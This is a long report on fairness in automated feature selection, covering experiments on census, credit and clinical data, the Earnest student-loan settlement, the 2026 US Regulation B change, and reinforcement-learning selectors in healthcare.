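In a simpler experiment on Adult, Monjezi and colleagues dropped a few features at random and found that the effect on the gap depended on the causal direction between gender and occupation. If gender influenced occupation, dropping working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points, while dropping education, relationship and age narrowed it by up to 13. If occupation influenced gender, dropping any of the sets they tried narrowed the gap. Such reversals are possible under Lechner and colleagues' theorem that a feature's effect on fairness depends on the other features.

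The method assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes, and real records are likely to violate both assumptions.

### When the population changes

Lenders and hospitals train models on past records and use them on later applicants and patients. The share of people with the favourable outcome often changes in between. In US census data, for example, the share of people earning over $50,000 rose from 30 percent in 2015 to 39 percent in 2016. Monjezi and colleagues simulated this kind of shift and reran the search with logistic regression.

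On the heart data, SelectKBest now widened the gap by up to 16 points and SelectFpr by up to 12. SelectPercentile widened it by up to 40 points on Adult and 41 on Bank. But the shift reduced the largest increase for SelectKBest on Bank from 29 points to 4. SelectFpr stayed within 2 points on four of the six data sets.

Deleting the sensitive attribute narrowed the gap less reliably after the shift. On the original data, deletion narrowed the gap by 2 to 9 points in five data sets and widened it by 5 points on the heart records. After the shift, every data set had at least one neighbour in which deletion widened the gap. The largest increase was 24 points, on Adult. A lender that checked its model only before the population changed could easily miss such an increase.

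### What has held up from 2021

The advice that Monjezi and colleagues were testing comes partly from *Fair Preprocessing* (2021), in which Biswas and Rajan collected 37 sequences of data-processing steps from programmers and earlier studies. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model and compared its predictions. They also tested common feature selectors individually with several types of model. Selecting a subset of features often increased unfairness on German credit, Adult and Bank records. One selector, SelectFpr, had little or no effect, which they attribute to its removing fewer features.

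The newer results broadly agree, but they suggest that SelectFpr may seem fair because it removes few features. With tens of thousands of records, even a weak link to the outcome passes a significance test, so SelectFpr may drop almost nothing. On the 297 heart records, where weak links are more likely to fail the test, its effects on the neighbours were as large as those of SelectKBest. But it also widened the gap by 10 points in one neighbour of Adult, so the number of features it keeps may not fully explain its effects.

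In one of Biswas and Rajan's own examples, automated selection appears to have almost closed the gap between men and women. They subtracted men's rate of good-credit predictions from women's, so a negative number favours men. On the German credit records, the difference was −0.117 without any processing and 0.005 after two steps, one of which was the selector SelectKBest. They found that SelectKBest narrowed the gap by changing predictions from good credit to bad for 3.6 percent of men and 1.1 percent of women, so the gap could shrink without any woman gaining a loan.

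This result is based on very few people. Biswas and Rajan tested on 30 percent of 1,000 records, and about 31 percent of the applicants in that data set are women. So 1.1 percent of the women in the test is about one person, and 3.6 percent of the men is seven or eight. The 2.5-point difference between those percentages also leaves most of the 12-point change unexplained. Biswas and Rajan warn that results on data sets this small vary a lot from one random split to another.

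In *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, Zhang and Harman (2021) found that a larger feature set improved fairness by 38 percent on average and also improved accuracy. More training data did not improve fairness, and could reduce it when the features were inadequate. The benefit of adding features fits Kleinberg and Mullainathan's argument that discarding information can hurt a disadvantaged group, and it suggests that a tight limit on the number of features may make fairness harder to achieve.

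Newer evidence supports a weaker version of this. On their original data sets, Monjezi and colleagues found that dropping features usually widened the gap, but only slightly. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, found no reliable benefit from adding features. They used Llama language models to predict which kind of housing each of 471 clients of a homelessness charity would reach. They measured the gap as the difference between a group's rate of correct predictions for an outcome and the rate for everyone with that outcome. When they gave a 17-billion-parameter model summaries of caseworkers' notes and emphasised the single most predictive feature, the client's best earlier housing placement, the average gap was 0.032. With up to ten further features, it ranged from 0.036 to 0.051.

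Emphasising the best predictor had mixed effects on the gap between groups. Without the notes, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0.331 to 0.615 and widened the average gap from 0.028 to 0.042. Lee and colleagues suggest that past placements reflect unequal access to housing. But in a larger model they had trained on the task, the same emphasis narrowed the gap from 0.071 to 0.042, again without the notes. They tested on 15 percent of the clients, or about 71 people, divided among four outcomes, so a handful of people could account for any of these changes.

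### Deleting the sensitive attribute from real policy data

Larger data sets from working public programmes give a better test of the simplest selection rule, which is to leave out the sensitive attribute. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tried it on four problems in which a model lists the cases most in need of help or inspection. They measured how much groups differed in the share of truly needy cases that reached the list. When models were chosen only for accuracy, the disparities ranged from 30 to 100 percent.

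| Problem | Cases | Features | Attribute removed | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School projects seeking donations, US | 210,310 | 319 | poverty level | somewhat better |
| Students at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | 801,242 | 220 | age relative to grade | somewhat better |
| Housing inspections, San José | 4,593 | 1,657 | median income | none |
| Mental-health outreach after jail, Kansas | 61,192 | 3,465 | race | slightly worse |

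Neither improvement removed the disparity, and the one for students moderately reduced precision, so fewer of the students on the list were going to drop out. The mixed results are not surprising, because a model with hundreds or thousands of features left has many ways to reconstruct the missing one. Lamba and colleagues add that a model may need the attribute to learn patterns that hold only in the disadvantaged group. Five years later, Monjezi and colleagues found the same inconsistency on different data, which supports the earlier conclusion.

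Setting a separate cut-off for each group, without changing the features, did remove the disparities on all four problems, with no appreciable loss of accuracy. If a programme can help 100 people, for example, its staff decide how many places each group gets so that the list includes the same share of the needy people in each group. Monjezi and colleagues found that a similar method held up across neighbours in only 5 of 15 combinations of model and data set. The two results are compatible, because Lamba and colleagues tested on later records from the same programmes, while Monjezi and colleagues searched for data on which the method would fail. Separate cut-offs also require the decision-maker to use group membership openly, which the law may not allow.

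### Language models that choose the attributes

A language model can select features without outcome data, using only what it has learned from text. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini to write short programs for decisions such as whether someone is a good credit risk. They generated 100 programs for each setting and varied the instructions about which attributes to use.

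They changed only the protected attribute in each person's record, such as male to female, and checked whether the decision changed. They called a program biased if this happened for more than 10 percent of people. This does not measure a gap between groups. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's programs that were biased by this definition, so 0 percent is the best possible result.

| Instruction | German credit, sex | Adult, sex | COMPAS, sex | COMPAS, race |
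|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every attribute | 62% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Choose the essential ones | 21% | 78% | 74% | 7% |
| First name what you would need, then choose | 1% | 36% | 58% | 80% |
| Same, after a warning that the attribute is protected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Forcing the model to use every feature was clearly a bad idea. When Gemini could choose, it produced biased programs for German credit 32 percent of the time. Asking GPT-4o to think first about which features it needed reduced bias by sex but increased bias by race in the COMPAS records, where the share of biased programs rose from 7 to 80 percent. Chen and colleagues do not explain this increase, but it suggests that a harmless-looking change to a prompt can determine whether a criminal-risk formula uses race.

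Starting from the instruction to choose essential attributes, they also tried four remedies that were less explicit about the protected attribute than the warning. On German credit, showing the model three unbiased programs lowered the share of biased programs from 21 to 15 percent, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it to 10 percent. Examples that included the reasoning brought it to zero. So did a loop in which one copy of the model wrote the program, a second audited it using the measured share of changed decisions, and a third revised it. Age bias was harder to remove. On Adult, the loop lowered the share of programs biased by age from 99 to 47 percent, and examples with reasoning lowered it to 6 percent.

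The zeros offer limited reassurance, because a program that ignores sex passes this test automatically, even if it relies on other attributes that reveal sex. Sonna and Grastien found that all the single applicants for car loans in the German records were men. A program that favoured these applicants would score zero and still approve more men. So the warning mostly leads the model to delete the sensitive attribute, the same step that gave uneven results on the four policy problems.

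GPT-4o is a 2024 model and no longer current, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a lender would get today. The test would have the same weakness with any model.

### Why a learning agent could behave differently

These studies are not fully independent, because Adult and COMPAS appear in three of them and German credit in two. Some of their agreement therefore comes from reusing the same records. The Adult data come from the 1994 census. Lamba and colleagues used newer and richer data, but they tested the removal of one attribute, not an automated selector.

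The three filters also score each feature separately, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent scores whole subsets. An agent might keep a pair of features that together serve the smaller group well, or it might find a combination that works as a proxy and that no filter would pick. The Bank results suggest that a reward based mostly on accuracy would do little to steer the agent away from a subset with a much wider gap. Researchers who have group labels could check this with little extra work by recording the gap for every subset an agent tries.

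## What do studies and legal cases show about credit decisions?

Experiments on old census files and German loan records are convenient, but they can't show what happens when a lender uses a proxy on its own applicants. A legal settlement in Massachusetts and a study of one European lender's applications provide more direct evidence. Neither involves a reinforcement-learning selector, which researchers have tried on loan-default data only as an experiment. People chose the disputed feature in the Massachusetts case, and the European study compares predictive models, not ways of selecting features. Both are still relevant to automated selection because they raise the question of whether a lender is responsible for a proxy it never intended to use, and US federal regulation on this question changed in July 2026.

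### A college's default rate as a feature

Earnest Operations is a US company that makes and refinances student loans. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it approved and priced them. The terms are in the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the state files in court instead of suing.

Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a score, and a higher score brought a better interest rate. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Suppose two applicants have the same income, the same debts and no missed payments, but one went to a college where 4 percent of borrowers default and the other to a college where 14 percent do. The second applicant gets a lower score because of what other people did, as in postcode rating,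 but based on college instead of neighbourhood. The attorney general alleged that the feature made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms.

People chose the variable at issue in the Massachusetts student loan case. The settlement describes the lender's original refinancing model as a scorecard with "human-selected variables and weights" that were thought to predict default. The headline of the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), refers to unlawful practices "through AI use", but the model counts as artificial intelligence only because the settlement defines the term to include any algorithmic tool used for automated lending decisions.

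Earnest denied the allegations, and no court decided whether they were true. The settlement gives no approval rates by race, so the size of the alleged disparity is unknown. The $2.5 million can't be attributed to the college variable alone because it also covers several other allegations, including that Earnest automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card.

Earnest had stopped using the default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. The settlement banned the company from using the rate in any current or future model, and also from using a college's rank.

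Two of the other allegations are more relevant to automated selection than the one about the college variable. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest had no firm procedure for determining whether the variables its staff chose would predict default, and it did not test its models for disparate impact. An automated selector would have addressed the first problem, since it keeps a feature only if the feature improves predictions, but not the second. If the college default rate did predict repayment, a selector might well have kept it, and the lender would then have had statistical support for a feature with the same effect on Black and Hispanic applicants.

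The attorney general also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters could override the refinancing model's recommendations, with no written policy on when to do so, and internal messages included underwriters' discussions of their own biases. A feature selector with such decisions as its target would pick features that predict what underwriters did rather than whether borrowers repay.

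Applicants had little chance of finding out for themselves. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and various versions of it lacked some of the educational variables in the models. Employees allegedly picked another reason when the real one was not listed. Earnest must now validate the reasons it gives, run fair-lending tests on its models every year and keep an inventory of the algorithms and the data used to train them.

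### 20,000 applications to a Southern European lender

The Earnest settlement gives no figures for the gap between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports such figures for a digital lender in Southern Europe, based on 20,000 anonymised applications. It compares what Alcarva calls a marginalised ethno-socioeconomic subgroup with other applicants. The default rate within twelve months was 15.2 percent. None of the baseline models received sensitive attributes.

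The last column of the table converts each disparate-impact ratio into approvals, assuming the lender approves 60 of every 100 applicants in the better-treated group.

| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Approvals per 100 in the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35 |
| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 | 51 |
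| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50 |

Leaving out the sensitive attributes did not equalise approvals. Some of the difference could reflect different repayment rates, but probably not all of it, since logistic regression also had an equal opportunity gap of 16.5 points.

The neural network was more accurate and had a wider disparity. It may have combined ordinary features into a proxy for group membership that logistic regression would miss, or it may have found real patterns of risk that happen to be more common in one group. We can't tell which from the AUC and the ratio. It would help to train a model to predict the group from the same features, as Ceccon and colleagues did with other data, and then see whether removing the features that predict the group narrows the disparity.

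Neither correction in the table changes the list of features. Reweighing makes some training records count more than others, so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. Each record's weight depends on how common its combination of group and outcome is. The weight is the share of records that would have that combination if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose 20 percent of applicants belong to group B and 85 percent of all applicants repay. The expected share of group B repayers is then 17 percent. If the actual share is only 15 percent, each of those records gets a weight of 17/15, or about 1.13. Group B defaulters make up 5 percent of records instead of the expected 3 percent, so each of their records gets a weight of 3/5, or 0.6.

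Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the prediction is correct. Here, the corrected model had a higher AUC and a much better ratio than the uncorrected logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. That seems reasonable for this lender, although whether losing a point or two of AUC matters depends on the lender's margins.

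Logistic regression's reported Brier score of 0.162 is a reason for caution. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. Predicting the overall default rate of 15.2 percent for every applicant would score 0.152 × 0.848, or 0.129, if the test applicants defaulted at that rate. The model ranked applicants usefully, but its probabilities were apparently worse than a constant guess. This can happen when researchers rebalance the training data to make defaults less rare. It matters because lenders use probabilities to set cut-offs and prices, and the disparate-impact ratio changes with the cut-off.

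The study also covers only one lender and one broad subgroup. Because that subgroup is defined partly by economic position, it would probably have lower approval rates under almost any model that uses income and debts. The study did not vary the feature subset, so it does not show how much of the disparity a different selection would have removed.

### The effects test and its removal

In the United States, a lender's legal risk from a ratio of 0.67 used to depend partly on what alternatives it had. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, bars lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had recognised an "effects test" since 1977. Under that test, a lender could face disparate-impact liability for a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately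 harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less disparate method could reasonably meet that need just as well.

The last condition is especially relevant to automated selection, because a wrapper or a reinforcement-learning agent may already have logged alternative subsets of features. Suppose the best subset a lender's selector finds includes a postcode rating, predicts repayment correctly for 82.0 percent of people and has a disparate-impact ratio of 0.70. Another subset it tried uses time in the current job instead of the postcode rating, is correct for 81.9 percent and has a ratio of 0.84. Under the effects test, an applicant's lawyer could have argued that the second subset served the lender as well as the first. The old regulation did not specify how much accuracy, if any, a lender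 had to give up.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, removed the effects test in a rule published in April 2026 and in force since 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not provide for the test. It also deletes a warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under it. Lenders still may not use race or sex as a variable. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics.

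### A proxy that nobody asked for

A lender that picks a postcode rating because it tracks race is still breaking the law. But the new Regulation B probably allows the lender to use the same rating if an automated selector picked it from 150 features because it raised accuracy by two points, since the selector's reward had nothing to do with race and the lender did not design the proxy. This is an inference from the rule's wording, which does not discuss automated selection, and a court could disagree.

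The case is harder to decide if the lender tests the model, learns that the postcode rating lowers approvals for Black applicants and keeps it anyway. The rule covers proxies that a lender designs or applies with the forbidden intention, so what the lender does after the test could count. But keeping a feature for its accuracy despite the effect is different from keeping it because of the effect. Some industry commenters asked the CFPB to specify in the rule that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove intentional discrimination, but it declined and left the courts to decide what evidence is enough.

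This gives lenders a reason not to test their models. A test that finds a proxy creates a record that the lender knew about it, which others may use as evidence against the lender if it does nothing. Some supporters of the rule asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' demographics to check compliance. The CFPB declined because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation. Whether lenders may use sensitive data for these tests is also a privacy question.

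The wording may also create a risk for lenders that try to correct the problem, because it covers proxies intended to advantage people. If a designer adds a fairness term to a selector's reward and the agent then keeps features that raise one group's approvals, a rejected applicant from another group could argue that the lender intended to advantage that group. The lender could reply that it only chose the less disparate of two equally accurate subsets, and that none of the features served as a proxy for group membership. That seems a good reply to me, but I'm not certain it would succeed.

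### The argument over the statute

The CFPB bases its argument mainly on the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of the person acting, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act refers to consequences when it forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and has no similar phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports instead of the text.

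Critics reply that the Supreme Court has not always required such a phrase. In the same 2015 case, it held that another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers property lending, allows disparate-impact claims even though that section has no language about effects. This is probably the strongest precedent against the CFPB's position. The CFPB answers that the Court explained this holding only briefly, and that the section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate-impact claims were possible. It finds no comparable exemption in the credit law.

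The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate-impact claims. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act three years later, and a 1976 Senate report cites *Griggs* as a guide to applying it. Regulators then interpreted the Act to cover disparate impact for about 50 years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting.

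The two sides also disagree about the practical effects. The CFPB argues that fear of liability may push lenders to consider race when they design policies, which could itself be unconstitutional, and may discourage them from using AI models that would expand access to credit. Opponents argue that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replies that intentional proxies remain illegal and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. This position is legally coherent, but it leaves people harmed by accidental proxies without a remedy under the regulation.

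Courts will have the final say on the revised ECOA rule, because since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the plaintiffs include two companies: BLDS, whose statistical analysis clients include financial institutions, and SolasAI, a software developer. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency.

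The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second challenge in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Where an accidental proxy can still be unlawful

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other housing-related loans. The US housing department has proposed repealing its regulations on these claims and leaving the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD proposes to rescind Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations*, 2026). Liability would survive the repeal because it comes from the statute as the Supreme Court interpreted it (Nixon Peabody law firm alert, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026).

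For credit cards, car loans and student loans, much now depends on the state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that civil rights protections in lending and other fields remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

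The Earnest settlement shows how state law can apply where federal law does not. The attorney general alleged that using the college default rate violated the federal credit law and therefore the state's consumer protection law. The new rule weakens that argument. But she also alleged that using the variable discriminated by race and was an unfair practice under the state law itself, a claim that does not depend on the federal effects test. A similar case could therefore still go ahead in Massachusetts, but an applicant in a state without such a law might have no claim.

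New Jersey recently adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A fairness term in a selector's reward might create the same dilemma.

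The Federal Trade Commission, like the CFPB, has stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). State officials and private plaintiffs can still sue, so a bank that lends nationally and issues mortgages has good reason to keep testing its models. A lender that offers only personal loans in a few permissive states has much less reason to do so.

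The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The resulting duties, which apply to credit scoring from December 2027, include examining training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty applies regardless of intent, so it covers a proxy whether an analyst or an algorithm selected it. For the Southern European lender, a ratio of 0.67 would warrant investigation before deployment.

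## What do studies show about clinical decisions?

The best-known biased clinical algorithm was biased because it predicted the cost of each patient's care and treated high cost as a sign of high need. US health systems buy software of this kind to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined this algorithm, a widely used product that affected millions of patients. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

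Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The product was an ordinary predictive model, and the study did not test feature selection methods, but the same prediction target would cause problems for any such method.

### What a selector does with cost as its target

Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in district A and $1,500 in district B, where clinics are scarce. The system offers help to anyone whose predicted yearly cost is at least $6,000. With perfect predictions, a patient in district A qualifies with three illnesses, but a patient in district B needs four.

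Suppose a selector has already kept the number of illnesses and is testing whether to add the district. If the districts are the same size, a model without the district predicts about $1,750 per illness for every patient, which is wrong for all of them. Adding the district makes the predictions exact and raises the reward, so the selector keeps it, and patients in district B drop down the list.

If the target were illness instead of cost, including the district as a feature could help district B. Suppose the records contain past spending but no count of illnesses. Spending of $6,000 then means three illnesses in district A and four in district B, so including the district raises the model's estimate for district B. The selector keeps the district under both targets, so a reviewer who looked only at the list of selected features could not tell whether including it would help district B.

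Changing the target requires a sound measure of illness, but a count of diagnoses has the same weakness as the diabetes records discussed earlier.

Cost can also be a feature. *Machine learning algorithm for early detection of end-stage renal disease* describes a model that predicts kidney failure from insurance and medical records. Its features include the yearly cost of specialist visits, medication costs, total claims and the number of urine tests per year. Their importance scores are low, but four cost features total 0.019, slightly more than the 0.018 for the recorded stage of kidney disease. This total is imprecise because importance scores don't simply add up when features overlap, as these do. Still, the model uses how much care people received as well as how ill they were.

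### A test result exists only if someone ordered the test

In the same kidney data, patients who went on to develop kidney failure had averaged 1.72 urine tests a year, compared with 1.39 for the others. Doctors presumably tested these patients more because they already looked unwell. That makes the number of tests useful for prediction, but that number also depends on whether a patient has a doctor, can get time off work and is taken seriously.

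An invented example shows how this can hurt a group. A disease affects 10 percent of people in both group A and group B. Doctors test 20 percent of the healthy people in each group, but they test 80 percent of the ill people in group A and only 50 percent in group B.

| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and tested | 72 | 5 |
| Ill and untested | 18 | 5 |
| Healthy and tested | 162 | 18 |
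| Healthy and untested | 648 | 72 |
| Share of untested people who are ill | 2.7% | 6.5% |

If the data include a column recording whether each person was tested, a selector will almost certainly keep it, because 30 percent of tested people are ill, compared with only 3.1 percent of untested people. A model without group membership then gives every untested person a risk of 3.1 percent, which is less than half the true risk for those in group B.

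This example assumes that the hospital eventually learns who was ill. If it counts only cases confirmed by a test, it records the five untested cases in group B as healthy, which skews the target as well.

Many researchers drop any feature with too many missing results before the selector starts. This is also a form of automated selection, and the cut-off varies a lot. *A novel explainable online calculator for contrast-induced AKI in diabetics*, which predicts kidney injury caused by the dye used in heart procedures, dropped every feature that was missing for 11 percent of patients or more. That removed glycated haemoglobin, the standard measure of diabetes control, even though the study was of people with diabetes. A similar project, *Predictive modeling for acute kidney injury after percutaneous coronary intervention*, dropped features only when more than 40 percent of values were missing,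 and filled the remaining gaps in numerical features with the median.

Neither dropping a test with many missing results nor filling in the gaps is neutral if one group is tested less often. Suppose a result is missing for 8 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B. A rule that drops any test with more than 11 percent of results missing would keep this test at a hospital where group B is a tenth of patients (9.7 percent missing overall) and drop it where group B is a third (13.7 percent missing). Filling the gaps with the median keeps the test but has the same drawback as filling in missing credit histories.

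Some clinical results are recorded but wrong. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, gives the example of pulse oximeters, fingertip devices that can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour. This has led to delayed or denied care. A rule about missing data would not catch the error, because the reading is there. A reward based on average accuracy would not catch it either if the readings are accurate for most patients.

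### Should clinical formulas use race?

Some clinical formulas have deliberately included race. The most disputed one uses age, sex and the level of a waste product called creatinine to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Older versions also included whether the patient was Black, and the 2009 version raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16 percent.

A clinic might refer patients to a kidney specialist when their estimated kidney function falls below 30. If the clinician selects "Black", a patient whose estimate would otherwise be 27 gets 31 and is not referred. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, this adjustment led to fewer specialist referrals and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. The office suggests switching to a newer equation that does not use race.

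The argument for the adjustment was that Black participants in the original studies had better kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. If that difference is real, any single equation without race must underestimate kidney function for Black patients, overestimate it for everyone else, or both. Underestimates also have drawbacks, because doctors use low estimates to reduce doses of drugs that the kidneys clear and to rule people out as kidney donors. The race-free equation can therefore help a patient who is seeking a transplant but leave the same patient worse off when starting chemotherapy.

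Opponents answer that race is a crude proxy for whatever causes the difference. The correction is the same for everyone a clinician marks as Black, including people of mixed ancestry and people whose muscle mass or diet is far from the study average.

Removing race can also make predictions worse for the group that the removal was meant to protect. In the testing example above, a model that includes a patient's group would raise its estimate for untested people in group B from 3.1 percent to the correct 6.5 percent. Lamba and colleagues found that deleting race from a model for mental-health outreach in Kansas made the results slightly less fair, possibly for a similar reason.

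But this benefit depends on what the model is trained to predict. If the hospital's records count only confirmed cases, the recorded rate in the same example is 8 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B. Using race to predict recorded cases moves group B's predicted rate further below its true rate of 10 percent. There is probably no general answer to whether race belongs in a clinical model, because it depends on why the groups differ in the records, which a selector cannot determine.

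### Selectors trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers have built reinforcement-learning feature selectors for clinical prediction, mostly to forecast outcomes after surgery. *Feature selection integrating Shapley values and mutual information in reinforcement learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied one to patients with end-stage kidney disease.

Shapley values and mutual information, the two measures in the title, are common ways of valuing a feature. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.50 with no features, 0.60 with age, 0.70 with a blood protein and 0.74 with both. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.07, and the blood protein's is 0.17. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty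 about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. Both measures are normally averages over all patients, so a feature that works only for the majority can score well on both unless the designer calculates them separately for each group.

Reporting results by group would be difficult with datasets of the size typical in this field. *Prediction of Postoperative Complications for Patients of End Stage Renal Disease* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2021), for example, used 3,220 records to predict major cardiac events after surgery. If a fifth of those records were set aside for testing and one patient in ten had such an event, there would be about 64 cases to divide among all the groups. If 32 of those patients were women, each missed case among them would change the detection rate for women by about 3 percentage points.

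A newer selector forecasts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it on surgical records from a hospital in Chongqing, China, in *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction*. An actor network takes a patient's preoperative data and summaries of the vital signs during surgery as input, and gives each feature a probability of being kept. The system draws a random subset using those probabilities and blanks out the rest. A critic network then predicts sepsis from the remaining features. The actor's reward depends on how the critic's error compares with that of a baseline model that also receives the full time series of vital signs.

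This design can keep different features for different patients, but it doesn't spare anyone a test. Unlike systems that choose which test to order next, the actor needs all its candidate features as input before it drops any.

Zhong and colleagues report detecting every case of sepsis with no false alarms. Taken literally, this means there was no equal opportunity gap between any groups in the test data, since no case was missed. But perfect scores are very unusual for sepsis. Among the earlier studies they review, one of liver-transplant patients reported 71.6 percent accuracy, and another detected 87 percent of cases up to 12 hours ahead. A common cause of perfect scores is a feature that reveals the outcome, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only once they suspect sepsis. An agent rewarded for accuracy would quickly select such a feature. Testing the selector at another hospital would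 be a good way to check for this.

### The agent that rationed counsellors' time

Research on reinforcement learning that chooses treatments offers better evidence on patient groups. The review *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that treatment policies trained on imperfect hospital records can pass on existing bias. It sorts the remedies into better data management, changes to the algorithm, and ensuring that clinicians understand the resulting policy.

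*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured such bias in data from PowerED, a trial for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, an agent assigned each patient a recorded call of under 5 minutes, a recorded call of 5 to 10 minutes, or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. The agent was meant to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time, and it had no fairness controls.

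Wang and colleagues then used the records of 207 patients to train new policies. All the policies could use two weekly scores, one for pain and one for how much the pain interfered with daily life. One version, which also used a sensitive attribute, gave more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients.

The researchers measured unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would change if the patient had belonged to a different group. This tests counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if only the person's group, and whatever follows from it, were different.

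| Attribute | Policy uses the attribute | Attribute removed | Attribute removed and scores corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| Age | 59% | 10% | 8% |
| Sex | 61% | 8% | 7% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 21% | 16% |

Removing the attribute worked much better here than in the four public programmes that Lamba and colleagues studied, probably because this agent had only two other features from which to reconstruct it. In simulations based on the trial, the policy without the attribute became less fair as the attribute's influence on the pain scores grew.

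Ethnicity was the hardest to remove. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. An agent that relies on reported pain could therefore send them fewer live calls, even without data on anyone's ethnicity.

The correction estimates what each patient's scores would have been in the other group. Suppose Hispanic patients report pain one point lower on average. For a Hispanic patient who reports a 5, the policy receives the 5 and an estimated 6. A non-Hispanic patient who reports a 6 produces the same pair, so both patients have the same chance of a live call. The method has to update these estimates every week because earlier scores and treatments affect later ones.

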